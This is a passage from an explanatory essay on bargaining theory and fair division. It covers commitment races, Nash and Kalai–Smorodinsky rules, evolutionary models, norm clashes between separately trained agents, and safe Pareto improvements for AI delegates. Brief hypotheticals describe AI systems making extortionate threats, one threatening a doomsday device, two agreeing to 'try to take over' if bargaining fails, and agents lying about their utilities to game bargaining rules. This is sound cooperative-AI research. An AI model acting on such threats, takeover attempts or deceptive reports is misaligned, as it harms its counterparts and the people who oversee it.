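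Thought experiments in which an early committer wins often involve something like a rock with an ultimatum. Everyone can see immediately that a rock can't respond to anything, so they can only accept its terms or get nothing. But according to the argument, real rocks have nothing to bargain with. An agent with real power might make itself equally unresponsive, but it couldn't count on others knowing this before they made their own commitments.

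One reader gave a different reason not to fear rocks, similar to Yudkowsky's reason for refusing a robot built to reject low offers. The reader argued that refusing a rock's terms is a response to the agent that decided to become a rock, and that if agents often became rocks, others would learn to refuse rocks in general.

Four days after publishing the argument, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses to deal with rocks, except those that became rocks without foreseeing this exception. The agent gets $2 instead of nothing when it meets one of these rocks, and the exception can't have encouraged the rock's decision, because the rock didn't know about it. Agents therefore seem to have good reason to make the exception. But if they do, an agent that turns itself into a rock without thinking about how others will respond gets $8, so agents again have a reason to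 race to commit before thinking.

The reader's argument might still answer this if an agent's refusal can somehow influence counterparts too simple to simulate it. The author thought such influence possible, since even a complex agent may decide by simpler rules that others can anticipate. The research note *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) also studies prediction between agents that influence each other without communicating or acting on each other causally.

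The author kept the more modest claim that agents can at least stop a small overlap between their demands from becoming a disaster. Under the proposed rule, each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves. It then destroys another 50 cents of the other's share for every dollar it ends up short of its own demand. If both demand $5.10 out of $10, each gets $4.70, not much worse than an even split. If both demand $6, each gets only $2. If both demand about $6.67 or more, neither gets anything, so the rule doesn't help two agents who have each committed to $8.

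## Whether fairness picks out one division

How much damage two agents do by disagreeing about a fair share depends on how far apart reasonable ideas of fairness can be. If two people dividing $10 value money in the same way and neither did more to earn it, almost every theory of fair division recommends $5 each, but the theories disagree when the bargainers differ.

### Two rules and a disputed split

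Theorists usually state rules of fair division in terms of utility, a number that measures how much a bargainer values an outcome, including a risky one. Let u and v be the utilities that an agreement gives the two bargainers, and let d₁ and d₂ be their utilities if they disagree. Nash proposed four conditions for a bargaining solution:

- Efficiency: no other agreement would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
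- Scale invariance: the choice doesn't depend on the units or the zero point used for either side's utility. Doubling all of one bargainer's numbers describes the same preferences, so it shouldn't change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule would not have chosen leaves its choice unchanged.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the agreement that maximizes (u − d₁)(v − d₂), the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement.

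In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the first three conditions and replaced independence with monotonicity. Suppose that, for every utility one bargainer might get, the most the other can get alongside it goes up or stays the same. Monotonicity requires that the other bargainer then end up no worse off. Their rule picks the efficient agreement at which

(u − d₁) / (u* − d₁) = (v − d₂) / (v* − d₂),

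where u* and v* are the most that each bargainer could get from any agreement the other would prefer to disagreement, or be indifferent to. Each side therefore gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

The two rules can give different divisions of a sum of money. Suppose A and B are dividing a sum of 1, and both get nothing if they disagree. If A takes x, A's utility is x and B's is √(1 − x). Each extra dollar matters less to B than the last, so B is cautious about risk. B values a quarter of the money for certain as highly as a coin toss for all of it.

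Nash's rule maximizes x√(1 − x), or equivalently its square, x²(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. The most either side could get is a utility of 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule sets x = √(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.618. The table compares these results with an even split of the money and the split that maximizes total utility.

| Rule | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
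|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Nash | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Greatest total utility | 75% | 25% | 0.750 | 0.500 |

Nash's rule is better for A, and would give it 66.7% of the money. Kalai and Smorodinsky's is better for B, and would give it 38.2%. If both insist on these shares, their demands add up to 104.9% and both get nothing, although each demand follows a respected theory of fairness. If B instead used Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, taking 38.2% as its fair share, it would refuse A's proposal about 7% of the time. If A wanted the greatest total utility and B wanted equal money, B would refuse about a third of the time.

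Each rule violates a condition that has some appeal, so it is hard to settle which is better. Suppose a law forbids A from taking more than two thirds of the money. Nash's rule still gives A 66.7%, since it wouldn't have chosen any of the forbidden splits. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A's share falls to 48.1%, because A's best possible outcome is now worse. A supporter of independence would say that A has lost nothing, because B was never going to agree to the forbidden splits. A critic could answer that those splits had some value to A, who might have offered to give them up in return for a similar concession from B.

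Nash's rule can also leave a bargainer worse off when its options improve. Suppose C and D can have utilities of 75 each, or 100 for one and nothing for the other, or any lottery over these. Nash's rule gives them 75 each. Now add an option that gives C 100 and D 70. For any utility C gets, D can now get at least as much as before, but Nash's rule picks the new option, which lowers D's utility to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each of them about 77. A defender of Nash's rule could reply that C's utility rises by a third while D's falls by 7%.

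Someone who thinks fairness is about money will reject both rules, because both give B less than half just for being cautious. The problem with maximizing total utility is that it requires a common scale for the two sides' utilities. If we doubled all of B's utility numbers, giving B everything would produce the greatest total.

These rules also take the disagreement outcome as given, so a bargainer can gain by making it worse for the other side. If one of two people dividing $10 could make disagreement cost the other $4, Nash's rule would give $7 to the person making the threat.

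The ROSE value (short for random-order surplus extraction) is a proposed solution that resists such threats in games where players can pay each other. Suppose Alice can only pay, and Bob has three options. One is worth $4 to him and nothing to Alice, another is worth $1 to him and $9 to Alice, and a third costs Alice $20 and gains him nothing. An older solution, the CoCo value, treats the harmful option as the default and divides the gains from avoiding it equally, which leaves Bob with $15 and Alice with a loss of $5. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to match the $4 he could get from his own best option, so Bob gets $4 and Alice $6, and the harmful option makes no difference. When both players can act, the ROSE value averages the results of each player going first. It is provably the only solution with certain properties, including resistance to threats, when one player can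 only pay, but the conditions needed for a general proof are less obvious. Some conditional threats still work, and without payments a game can have several ROSE outcomes to bargain over. A reader also pointed out that, under the ROSE value, a baker who would otherwise throw a loaf away gets only a cent for it, which few people would call fair.

### Adding something to the demand game

All of these rules include a standard of fairness among their conditions. Game theorists have also tried to derive a single division from how selfish players would bargain, but each attempt adds something that the bare demand game lacks.

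Nash made one such attempt in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (*Econometrica*, 1953). He made the players slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible, so the chance that both demands can be met falls smoothly as they rise past the limit. As this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches his bargaining solution.

For example, suppose the demands add up to about $10, and asking for one more cent raises the chance of disagreement by 0.2 percentage points, whoever asks. A player demanding $8 would gain a cent but lose 1.6 cents on average from the extra risk, so it should ask for less. A player demanding $2 would lose only 0.4 cents, so it should ask for more. The gain and the loss are equal for both players only at $5 each, so neither has reason to change its demand there. The same argument gives A two thirds of the money in the earlier example, because with that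 split an extra hundredth of the money would raise either side's utility by about 1.5%.

The result depends on both players being unsure in the same way. If one player thought an extra cent was half as risky as the other did, it would demand about twice as much. The result also concerns players who are unsure how much money is available, rather than players who are unsure what their counterpart will demand.

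Harsanyi and Selten's concept of risk dominance deals more directly with doubts about the other side. Comparing two equilibria means calculating, for each one, what each player would lose by switching alone to its part in the other. The equilibrium with the larger product of losses is risk dominant.

For example, if the demands are $8 and $2, the player asking for $8 would lose $3 by asking for $5 instead. The player asking for $2 would lose $2 by asking for $5, because the demands would no longer be compatible. The product of these losses is 6. If both demand $5, a player who switched to $8 would lose $5 and a player who switched to $2 would lose $3, so the product is 15. The even split has the larger product, so it is risk dominant. It also withstands more doubt about the other player's demand, since asking for $8 instead of $5 raises a player's expected payoff only if the chance that the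 other asks for $2 is above the earlier threshold of 62.5%.

Of two efficient splits in the demand game, the one with the larger product of utilities is risk dominant, so this test also leads to Nash's rule. But the test assumes that a player in doubt has no reason to expect one equilibrium more than the other. An agent that starts out believing 70% of its counterparts will yield has such a reason, and it will demand $8.

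Rubinstein's 1982 model replaces the single pair of demands with an unlimited series of offers. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by a discount factor d, which is between 0 and 1. Let s be the share that a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets s one round later, which is worth ds now. The current proposer must therefore offer ds and keeps 1 − ds. Since this must equal s,

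s = 1 / (1 + d).

If d is 0.5, the first proposer keeps two thirds. If d is 0.9, it keeps 52.6%, and as d approaches 1 its share approaches half. If d is 0, waiting is worthless, so the game is in effect an ultimatum game and the proposer keeps everything. If the two sides have different discount factors, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is its own factor and d₂ the responder's. A proposer with a factor of 0.9 facing a responder with a factor of 0.95 gets about 34%. In the example of A and B, A's share approaches 66.7%, the same as in Nash's division, as delay matters less to both sides.

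The players in Rubinstein's model do not care about fairness, so the even split between equally patient players is derived rather than assumed. But the derivation relies on subgame perfection to rule out the threats of refusal that could otherwise support any division. It therefore excludes the binding commitments that Schelling described and the policies of refusal that LDT recommends. It also requires each player to know how patient the other is and to follow a fixed order of offers.

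All three derivations lead to Nash's rule, at least in the limit, and this agreement may help make the rule a focal point. But B does better under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and could reasonably ask why it should accept any of the added assumptions.

An experiment by Birkeland, described in Birkeland and Tungodden's *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, shows that people's own ideas of fairness can override Rubinstein's prediction. Participants earned money by typing, and the experimenter randomly assigned each of them a high or low rate of pay. They then bargained in pairs over their combined earnings, making alternating offers with a discount factor of 0.96, for which Rubinstein's model predicts a nearly even split. In all 15 cases where the two had typed the same amount at the same rate, they split the money evenly. In the 97 cases where the amount or the rate differed, 51% of the splits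 were unequal. The bargaining also took longer in these cases, with 22 of the 97 lasting more than five rounds, compared with one of the 15.

Birkeland and Tungodden also show that caring about fairness can make agreement impossible. In their model, each bargainer has a share it considers fair, and the more it cares about fairness, the closer its minimum acceptable share is to that fair share. Suppose one bargainer did 70% of the work and thinks 70% is fair, while the other thinks half is fair. If each will accept nine tenths of its fair share, their minimums are 63% and 45%, which add up to 108%, so no division satisfies both. If each will accept eight tenths, the minimums are 56% and 40%, which add up to 96%, so they can agree. Two purely selfish bargainers would always have some deal that both preferred to nothing, and so would two who cared a great deal about fairness but agreed on what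 was fair.

### Whether fair division evolves

Bargainers might also come to expect fair demands from experience rather than theory. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) summarises a 1993 model by Young in which members of two populations bargain in pairs. Each chooses the best response to a sample of past bargains, but occasionally makes a mistake. In the long run, one convention emerges, and it matches Nash's solution. If the two populations are alike, this convention is the even split.

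We can see why by counting the mistakes needed to upset a convention. Suppose demands are in whole dollars and one side customarily gets $8 and the other $2. A player on the $8 side does better by asking for $7 if more than one in eight of the counterparts in its sample asked for $3. Under an even split, a player does better by asking for $4 only if more than one in five asked for $6. A run of mistakes is therefore more likely to upset the unequal convention.

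The side that looks at more past bargains has an advantage, because it takes more mistakes to change its mind. If its samples are twice as large as the other side's, it ends up with about two thirds of the money. Dawid and Dermietzel report that Nash's solution is still selected after several changes to the model, but not in most versions where bargainers first make investments that increase the money to be divided and can't write contracts about those investments. If mistakes are rare, an unequal convention could also last a very long time before enough mistakes happened together to end it.

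Young's players respond to past demands without considering how their counterparts reason. The agents in Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997) come closer to mutual modelling, because they may recognize each other's strategies. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect from the other side. When the amount to be divided is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an even split.

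Greedy agents depend on others to give way. If everyone else either adapts or insists on $5, agents that demand $8 can spread only if more than 62.5% adapt, and agents that demand the whole $10 can spread only if more than half do. The even split is therefore stable as long as most of the population insists on it.

In this model, the even split follows from who meets whom. Everyone in a population can demand $5 without clashing, but they can't all demand more. If sellers met only buyers, sellers who insisted on $7 would do well with buyers who insisted on $3. In Dawid and Dermietzel's version, two agents that both adapt also split the money evenly, but only because the model assumes this.

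The result changes when the amount to be divided is uncertain. Two agents that both insist on $5 get nothing if the amount turns out to be only $8, so it helps to be flexible. Ellingsen finds that sophisticated agents survive if there is enough uncertainty. The working-paper version, Ellingsen (1995), adds that flexible agents attract greedy ones, so some bargains may end in conflict.

Dawid and Dermietzel found that the even split can collapse without this uncertainty too. They simulated 100 agents who could demand any number of tenths of the sum or adapt to the other side. From time to time, agents copied others, favouring strategies that had earned more, but 1% of the time they picked a strategy at random instead. When the researchers left out the option to adapt, nearly everyone soon demanded half. When they included it, one typical run stayed close to the even split until about halfway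 through its 50,000 periods. Bargaining then broke down for almost 10,000 periods before the even split returned.

The collapse began with a slow rise in the number of agents that adapt. While everyone splits evenly, these agents earn exactly as much as agents that insist on half, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. Once they were common enough, a few agents that demanded everything did very well, and others copied them. The greedy agents soon displaced everyone else, leaving nobody to give in to them, and average earnings fell close to zero.

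How often this happened depended on how the agents learned. In one set of runs, all the agents revised their strategies every 50 periods, and each copied the most successful of five agents chosen at random. On average, demands then differed from half by 22% of the whole sum, and agents earned 0.297 per bargain out of a possible 0.5. When each copied the most successful agent in the whole population, the average difference fell to about 3% and earnings rose to 0.46. A proof that the even split is stable therefore doesn't show that a population will keep to it when small errors continue.

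Reputation can also make fairness profitable in the ultimatum game. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) shows that fairness evolves if proposers can find out something about which offers a responder has accepted before. Later proposers may then learn that a responder accepted $1 and offer no more. Suppose a responder has one more bargain to come, and the next proposer would offer $5 instead of $1 after hearing that the responder had refused $1. Refusing earns the responder more on average if the chance that the next proposer hears of it is above 25%. *The spatial ultimatum game* (Page, Nowak and Sigmund, 2000) finds that, without such information, natural selection favours low offers when anyone can meet anyone, though fairer outcomes evolve when players interact only with their neighbours.

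A known record has the same role here as prediction has in the LDT argument, and neither explains why responders should reject offers below half.

Responders may keep refusing low offers even with no reputation to protect. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied players who learn while constantly making small errors. They argue that the payoffs of the ultimatum game make responders more prone to error than proposers. A responder who wrongly refuses $1 loses only that dollar, so has little incentive to learn to accept it, whereas the proposer loses $9 and quickly learns to offer more. Learning therefore readily leads to equilibria that are not subgame-perfect. Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, notes that models of this kind have stable equilibria in which proposers make fairly equal offers and responders refuse low ones, which partly matches how people behave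 in experiments.

These models derive fairness to some extent, since none of them requires agents to value it. Ellingsen gets the even split from a population whose members meet their own kind, and Young gets it from two populations with equally good records of the past. Nowak and colleagues explain why responders refuse low offers, but their reputational mechanism doesn't by itself determine what counts as low. None of the models shows that agents who understood each other's reasoning would have to arrive at the same division.

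### Agents trained under different norms

Separately trained AI systems might lack the common convention that people with a shared history may have settled on. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when agents that learned separately have to bargain. They use "normative disagreement" for cases where agents have learned incompatible principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit both.

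One of their test games is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing. If the game is symmetric, they can toss a coin they can both see, which is acceptable under every impartial rule. An asymmetric game is harder. Suppose that choosing Bach together pays 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and choosing Stravinsky together pays 2 to each. Bach gives the greater total, but Stravinsky gives more to the player who gets less. Tossing a coin between the two concerts gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes Nash's product.

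Impartial rules can still eliminate some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give an example where one option pays the two bargainers 15 and 10, and the other pays them 1 and 11. The second option is efficient, but no impartial rule would choose it because it has a lower total and a lower minimum.

The researchers trained agents with two kinds of algorithm. One, a form of Tit for Tat, learns the form of cooperation that maximizes a given measure of welfare and punishes a counterpart that departs from it. Some of these agents maximized total welfare, while others used a measure that also penalized inequality. The other algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), accounts for how the opponent will learn but has no explicit standard of fairness.

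In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In two asymmetric bargaining games, separate training reduced performance mildly when the agents shared a measure of welfare and severely when they did not. In the concert game, LOLA agents settled on different efficient outcomes in different training runs, so they sometimes failed to coordinate even though nobody had given them different norms. In a bargaining version of the Coin Game, Tit for Tat agents sometimes punished a counterpart's attempts at a fair outcome as defection.

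Agents did better when they could follow more than one norm. The researchers gave some agents a list of acceptable welfare measures, and these agents picked again at random when they found that their counterpart was using a different one. In the concert game, they then failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. If two agents accept the same two measures and choose between them at random, choosing again after every clash, they will clash once on average before they match.

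This flexibility can be exploited. An agent that accepts either norm will always end up following the egalitarian one if its counterpart accepts nothing else. In the numerical example, the player who could have had 4 gets 2. Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can avoid this trade-off. If two agents each follow a policy that is in equilibrium under a different norm, neither can get more than it would have by conforming to the other's norm. A policy that did better than this against a range of norms would no longer be in equilibrium, so a counterpart could exploit it. If both policies also punish any departure permanently, both players can eventually end up with their minimax payoffs or less.

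This is an early result from small networks playing simple games, and the agents knew each other's rewards. The researchers chose the welfare measures for the Tit for Tat agents. They also discarded some training runs, including those in the concert game where agents trained to maximize total welfare learned the egalitarian outcome instead. The experiments show that a clash of norms can leave agents worse off, but they give little evidence of how often separately trained agents would have clashing norms. Araujo and Uhlig later found wide variation in language models' offers, which suggests that differences in norms can be large, although an offer also reflects what the proposer expects the responder to accept.

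Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which axioms should govern their choice, hoping this would resolve their initial disagreements. It might, but the agents would have a stake in the answer. In the example of A and B, A gets more if they adopt independence of irrelevant alternatives and B gets more if they adopt monotonicity, so they would also be bargaining over the axioms.

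## Procedures for when the two sides' demands clash

Two agents who disagree about what is fair, or about which axioms should decide it, may still be able to do better than getting nothing. It is difficult to reduce the losses from incompatible demands without rewarding the agent who demands more.

### Accepting less if the other side does too

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair. Its example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An agent that thinks 12 each is fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its counterpart 14. Otherwise, any counterpart that could read its code would offer it only that deal.

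Now suppose the counterpart sincerely thinks the fair outcome is 11 for the agent and 13 for itself. (This game's payoffs don't quite allow that, but the numbers are only an illustration.) If the agent accepted that outcome, others would have a reason to adopt the same view of fairness. But the agent can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the counterpart. The counterpart would have got 12 by agreeing with the agent about what is fair, so its different view gained it nothing. The counterpart can accept for the same reason, since the agent gets less than the 11 the counterpart considers fair. Each side thinks the terms are unfair, but both do better than the 8 each would get without a deal.

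To find such a compromise, each agent prepares a list of offers. The list begins with the outcome the agent considers fair, and each later offer is worse for the agent and slightly worse for the counterpart. For example, it might go from 100 each to 98 for the agent and 99 for the counterpart, then to 96 and 98. The agents settle where their lists meet. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent could end its list well before the disagreement outcome if the offers become too lopsided, and accept disagreement as a last resort.

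Suppose Alice thinks she and Bob should get $5 each, while Bob thinks the fair split is $6 for him and $4 for her. Alice's list starts at her split and takes 20 cents off Bob's share for every dollar she gives up. Bob's list starts at his split and takes 20 cents off Alice's share for every dollar he gives up. The lists meet where Alice gets $3.75 and Bob gets $4.75. Bob would have got $5 by accepting an even split. If he had claimed $7, the lists would have met at $2.50 for Alice and $4.50 for him, so claiming more costs him money, although it costs Alice more.

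The reduction has to be a real loss to the other side. Suppose a seller responds to a buyer's low price by selling only half as many paperclips. If the shop next door makes the same offer, the buyer can buy half from each shop and lose nothing.

In a comment on the proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested a variant in which each side gets exactly what the other thinks it is due. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent would get 11 and the counterpart 12, so both would do better than with 10 and 11. The next table compares the results for Alice and Bob.

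| Procedure | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their fair shares | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bob demands $6 and Alice uses Yudkowsky's acceptance rule | $3.33 | $4.99 | $8.32 |
| Descending lists with a 20-cent reduction | $3.75 | $4.75 | $8.50 |
| Armstrong's variant | $4 | $5 | $9 |
| Alice yields | $4 | $6 | $10 |

Armstrong's variant is the most efficient outcome in which neither side gets more than the other thinks is fair. The agents might reach it on their own. If Alice stopped reducing Bob's share and he kept his list the same, she would get $3.80 instead of $3.75. A reader who worked out a continuous version of the lists found that both agents have this incentive to keep shrinking their reductions, which brings them ever closer to Armstrong's result.

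But the reductions also make Bob care how Alice fares. Under Armstrong's variant, Bob gets $5 whether he thinks Alice is due $4 or $1, so he can harm her without losing anything himself. Another reader imagined "pirates", agents that maximize their own payoff but break ties by choosing the outcome that is worse for the other side. Even a tiny reduction would give a pirate a reason not to harm Alice. Without a reduction, a little spite or random noise in Bob's reasoning could cost her several dollars.

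Yudkowsky raised a related problem about populations. If bolder claims carry no penalty, a single agent that accepts worse terms gives everyone a reason to make such claims. But two agents that both make bolder claims lose a lot when they meet. A very lenient acceptance rule has the same weakness when some responders yield.

A later formal version of the proposal gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The players choose an outcome that is in everyone's fair set, such that no other such outcome is better for everyone. For this to work, each player must always have a response to the others' actions that leaves it unexploited, and its acceptable responses must vary continuously, in a technical sense, as the others' actions change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is in every fair set.

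For example, suppose two players can each pay $1 to give the other $2, and each chooses a probability of paying. Each thinks it fair for the other to pay every time and for itself to pay 90% of the time, which would give it $1.10 and the other 80 cents on average. If a player gets less than $1.10, it requires the other to get less than 80 cents, by at least 10 cents for every dollar of its own shortfall. The best outcome in both fair sets is for each to pay about 77% of the time, which gives each about 77 cents. If both always paid, each would get $1, so a fairly small disagreement costs them nearly a quarter of the gain.

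The procedure doesn't always produce a single answer. If one player is content to pay regardless of what the other does, and the other objects only to being exploited, every outcome in which the first player pays is in both fair sets. These outcomes range from a $1 gain to a $1 loss for the first player.

### Why efficient rules reward lying

All these compromises fall short of the Pareto boundary. The agents could instead agree on an efficient rule, report their utilities and accept the result, but such a rule sometimes rewards an agent for lying about its utilities. Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves this for any rule that always picks an outcome (possibly a lottery) on the boundary of the reported utilities and gives both sides the same utility when the problem looks the same from both sides.

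His proof uses two situations that look identical once one person has lied. The table gives Alice's utility first and Bob's second.

| Option | True utilities, first situation | True utilities, second situation | Reported utilities after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Q | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| R | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| S | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
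| T | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

1. In the first situation, if both are honest, the rule must pick R, which gives each of them 0.95.
2. Suppose Bob reports that R is worth only 0.4 to him. The boundary of the reported utilities then consists of lotteries between P and R and lotteries between R and Q. Any lottery between P and R that gives P some chance is really worth more than 0.95 to Bob, so his lie pays unless the rule picks R, Q or a lottery between them.
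3. In the second situation, if both are honest, the rule must pick T, which gives each of them 0.55.
4. Suppose Alice reports that R is worth 0.95 to her and S is worth 0.6. The reported utilities are now the same as after Bob's lie, so the rule must make the same choice. If it picks R, Q or a lottery between them, Alice really gets at least 0.6, and her lie pays.

So whatever the rule does with these reports, it rewards either Bob in the first situation or Alice in the second. For example, a rule that equalized their reported utilities would pick P with probability 11/31 and R with probability 20/31. According to the reports, each would get about 0.61, but Bob would actually get about 0.97.

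Bob gains only 0.02 in that example, but lies can have much larger effects. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, a liar who knows the other side's preferences can force any available option that both sides really prefer to disagreement. The liar does this by claiming that every other option would be worse for it than disagreement. In the example where two people's AI assistants schedule a meeting, the second person could claim that only slot 2, their favourite, is better than not meeting. If the first person made the same claim about slot 1, no slot would seem acceptable to both, and they wouldn't meet.

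*Lying in negotiations*, also by Armstrong, extends this to bargaining solutions in general. If a solution would give some outcome to an honest person with suitable preferences, a liar can get that outcome by claiming to have those preferences. Tossing a coin and letting the winner choose gives nobody a reason to lie, but it wastes much of the gain. In the first situation above, Alice and Bob would average 0.5 each instead of 0.95. Armstrong suspects that only variants of this method remove the incentive to lie.

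These results assume that the liar knows the other side's true utilities and that the other side believes the lie. Armstrong suggests that bargainers could inspect each other's code or history, hide their own preferences, or trade with many people at once, which makes it harder to find one lie that works on everybody.

Descending lists remove only the gain from claiming a different idea of fairness. If Alice's idea of a fair split depends on what Bob says he values, he can still mislead her about where her list should start by misstating his values.

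### Why an agent might refuse to take part

A procedure that limits the damage from a clash can also make a clash more likely. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems: Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy thinks Friendly will back down to avoid a damaging conflict. If Clippy agreed to use descending lists, Friendly might demand more, knowing that a clash would do less damage. Clippy therefore refuses to use them.

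The $5-or-$8 example shows how this can happen. Suppose Clippy demands $8 and expects Friendly to yield 80% of the time, for fear of getting nothing. Clippy then averages $6.40. Under Armstrong's variant, Friendly would get $2 whether it yielded or insisted on $5, so it would have no reason to yield. If it always insisted, Clippy would get only $5 and would do better without the variant.

Friendly could solve this by committing to demand no more if Clippy takes part than if it refuses. If Friendly still yielded 80% of the time, Clippy would average $7.40 by taking part, and Friendly's average would rise from $1.60 to $2. Both would gain, but Clippy needs to believe the commitment. It would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder than verifying what Friendly will do now. DiGiovanni adds that the solution depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's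 decision to take part.

### Improvements that leave the demands alone

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in 2022 for players who act through delegates. The players don't know how the delegates will play and can't put probabilities on it, but they can give the delegates a different game, with other actions or payoffs. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every way the delegates might play (subject to some mild assumptions), each player does at least as well as they would have in the original game.

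DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives a more general definition. Let p be the programs that determine how the players act, and let f be a change to those programs. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every player i and every p in the set under consideration, where uᵢ is the player's payoff.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two countries that would by default go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the first country would win 60% of the time, and a war would cost each side 3. On average, war would be worth 3 to the first country and 1 to the second, while the lottery would be worth 6 and 4. The countries have to agree on the odds, though not on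 who deserves the territory, and either may suspect the other of bluffing about its strength and have no way to check.

Another example is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something the agent really values. Suppose a company's negotiating system cares as much about keeping a worthless file as about avoiding damage to the company. If the system is as likely to give in to a threat to delete the file as to a threat of real damage, and deletion is slightly easier to carry out, an extortionist should prefer to threaten the file. The extortionist can demand about as much as before, but if the system refuses, the company loses only the file. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. According to the organisation's page *Surrogate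 goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year.

The guarantee is only that the new game for the delegates is always an improvement on the original. Oesterheld has pointed out that the players might have had other options better than both, so the guarantee doesn't show that they should choose the new game over every other game they could have given the delegates.

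### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to program games. A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. When it is paired with another renegotiating program, it computes what the two defaults would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. In every other case, a renegotiating program uses its default. In the scheduling example, if the defaults demand different slots, both programs could propose slot 3, which is worth 1 to each person.

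The improvement can be modest. In an example from the research agenda, two AI systems bargain over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Through their renegotiating programs, the systems keep these demands but agree that if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under one main condition, players never expect to lose by adding some form of renegotiation to the program they would otherwise submit. Each player must be certain that if another program doesn't reach a new agreement with theirs, it will respond exactly as it would have to their original program. This rules out programs that make bolder demands of anyone willing to renegotiate. The result shows only that renegotiating is at least as good as not renegotiating, so to conclude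 that players will renegotiate, we must also assume that they do so when they expect no difference.

The players still have to agree on an improvement. If both demand $8 and would get nothing without an agreement, each might propose $8 for itself and $2 for the other, which repeats the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Players needn't bargain over the selection rule, because they can get the same results under any rule by changing the sets they announce. They do need to use the same rule, but this is a coordination problem, like choosing a common programming language.

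With sets, players can secure what the paper calls the Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome. In the $5-or-$8 game, the efficient outcomes are $8/$2, $5/$5 and $2/$8, so two agents who both demanded $8 would get at least $2 each. In the scheduling example, each person gets at least 1.

An agent can offer this much without rewarding stubbornness. If Bob gets $2 after a clash, that is no more than he would have got by yielding. If Alice were willing to let him have $5 after a clash, he would have a good reason never to yield to her. The principle resembles Yudkowsky's, but Alice limits Bob to what he would get by giving in completely, whereas Yudkowsky would let him have almost as much as Alice thinks is fair.

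The set an agent announces has to depend on the other program. Suppose Alice always included $2 each as an acceptable outcome. This would help her against a program that accepts nothing better for her, but against a program that would let her have more, the selection rule might still pick $2 each. She should include it only when she would otherwise do worse.

The guarantee also requires players to be certain that nobody will punish them for using such sets, and that if they add outcomes of this limited kind, the other side will at most respond by adding similar outcomes to its own set. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this is plausible because the additions don't make the other side better off than it would be by conceding. They also assume that players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read each other's code perfectly.

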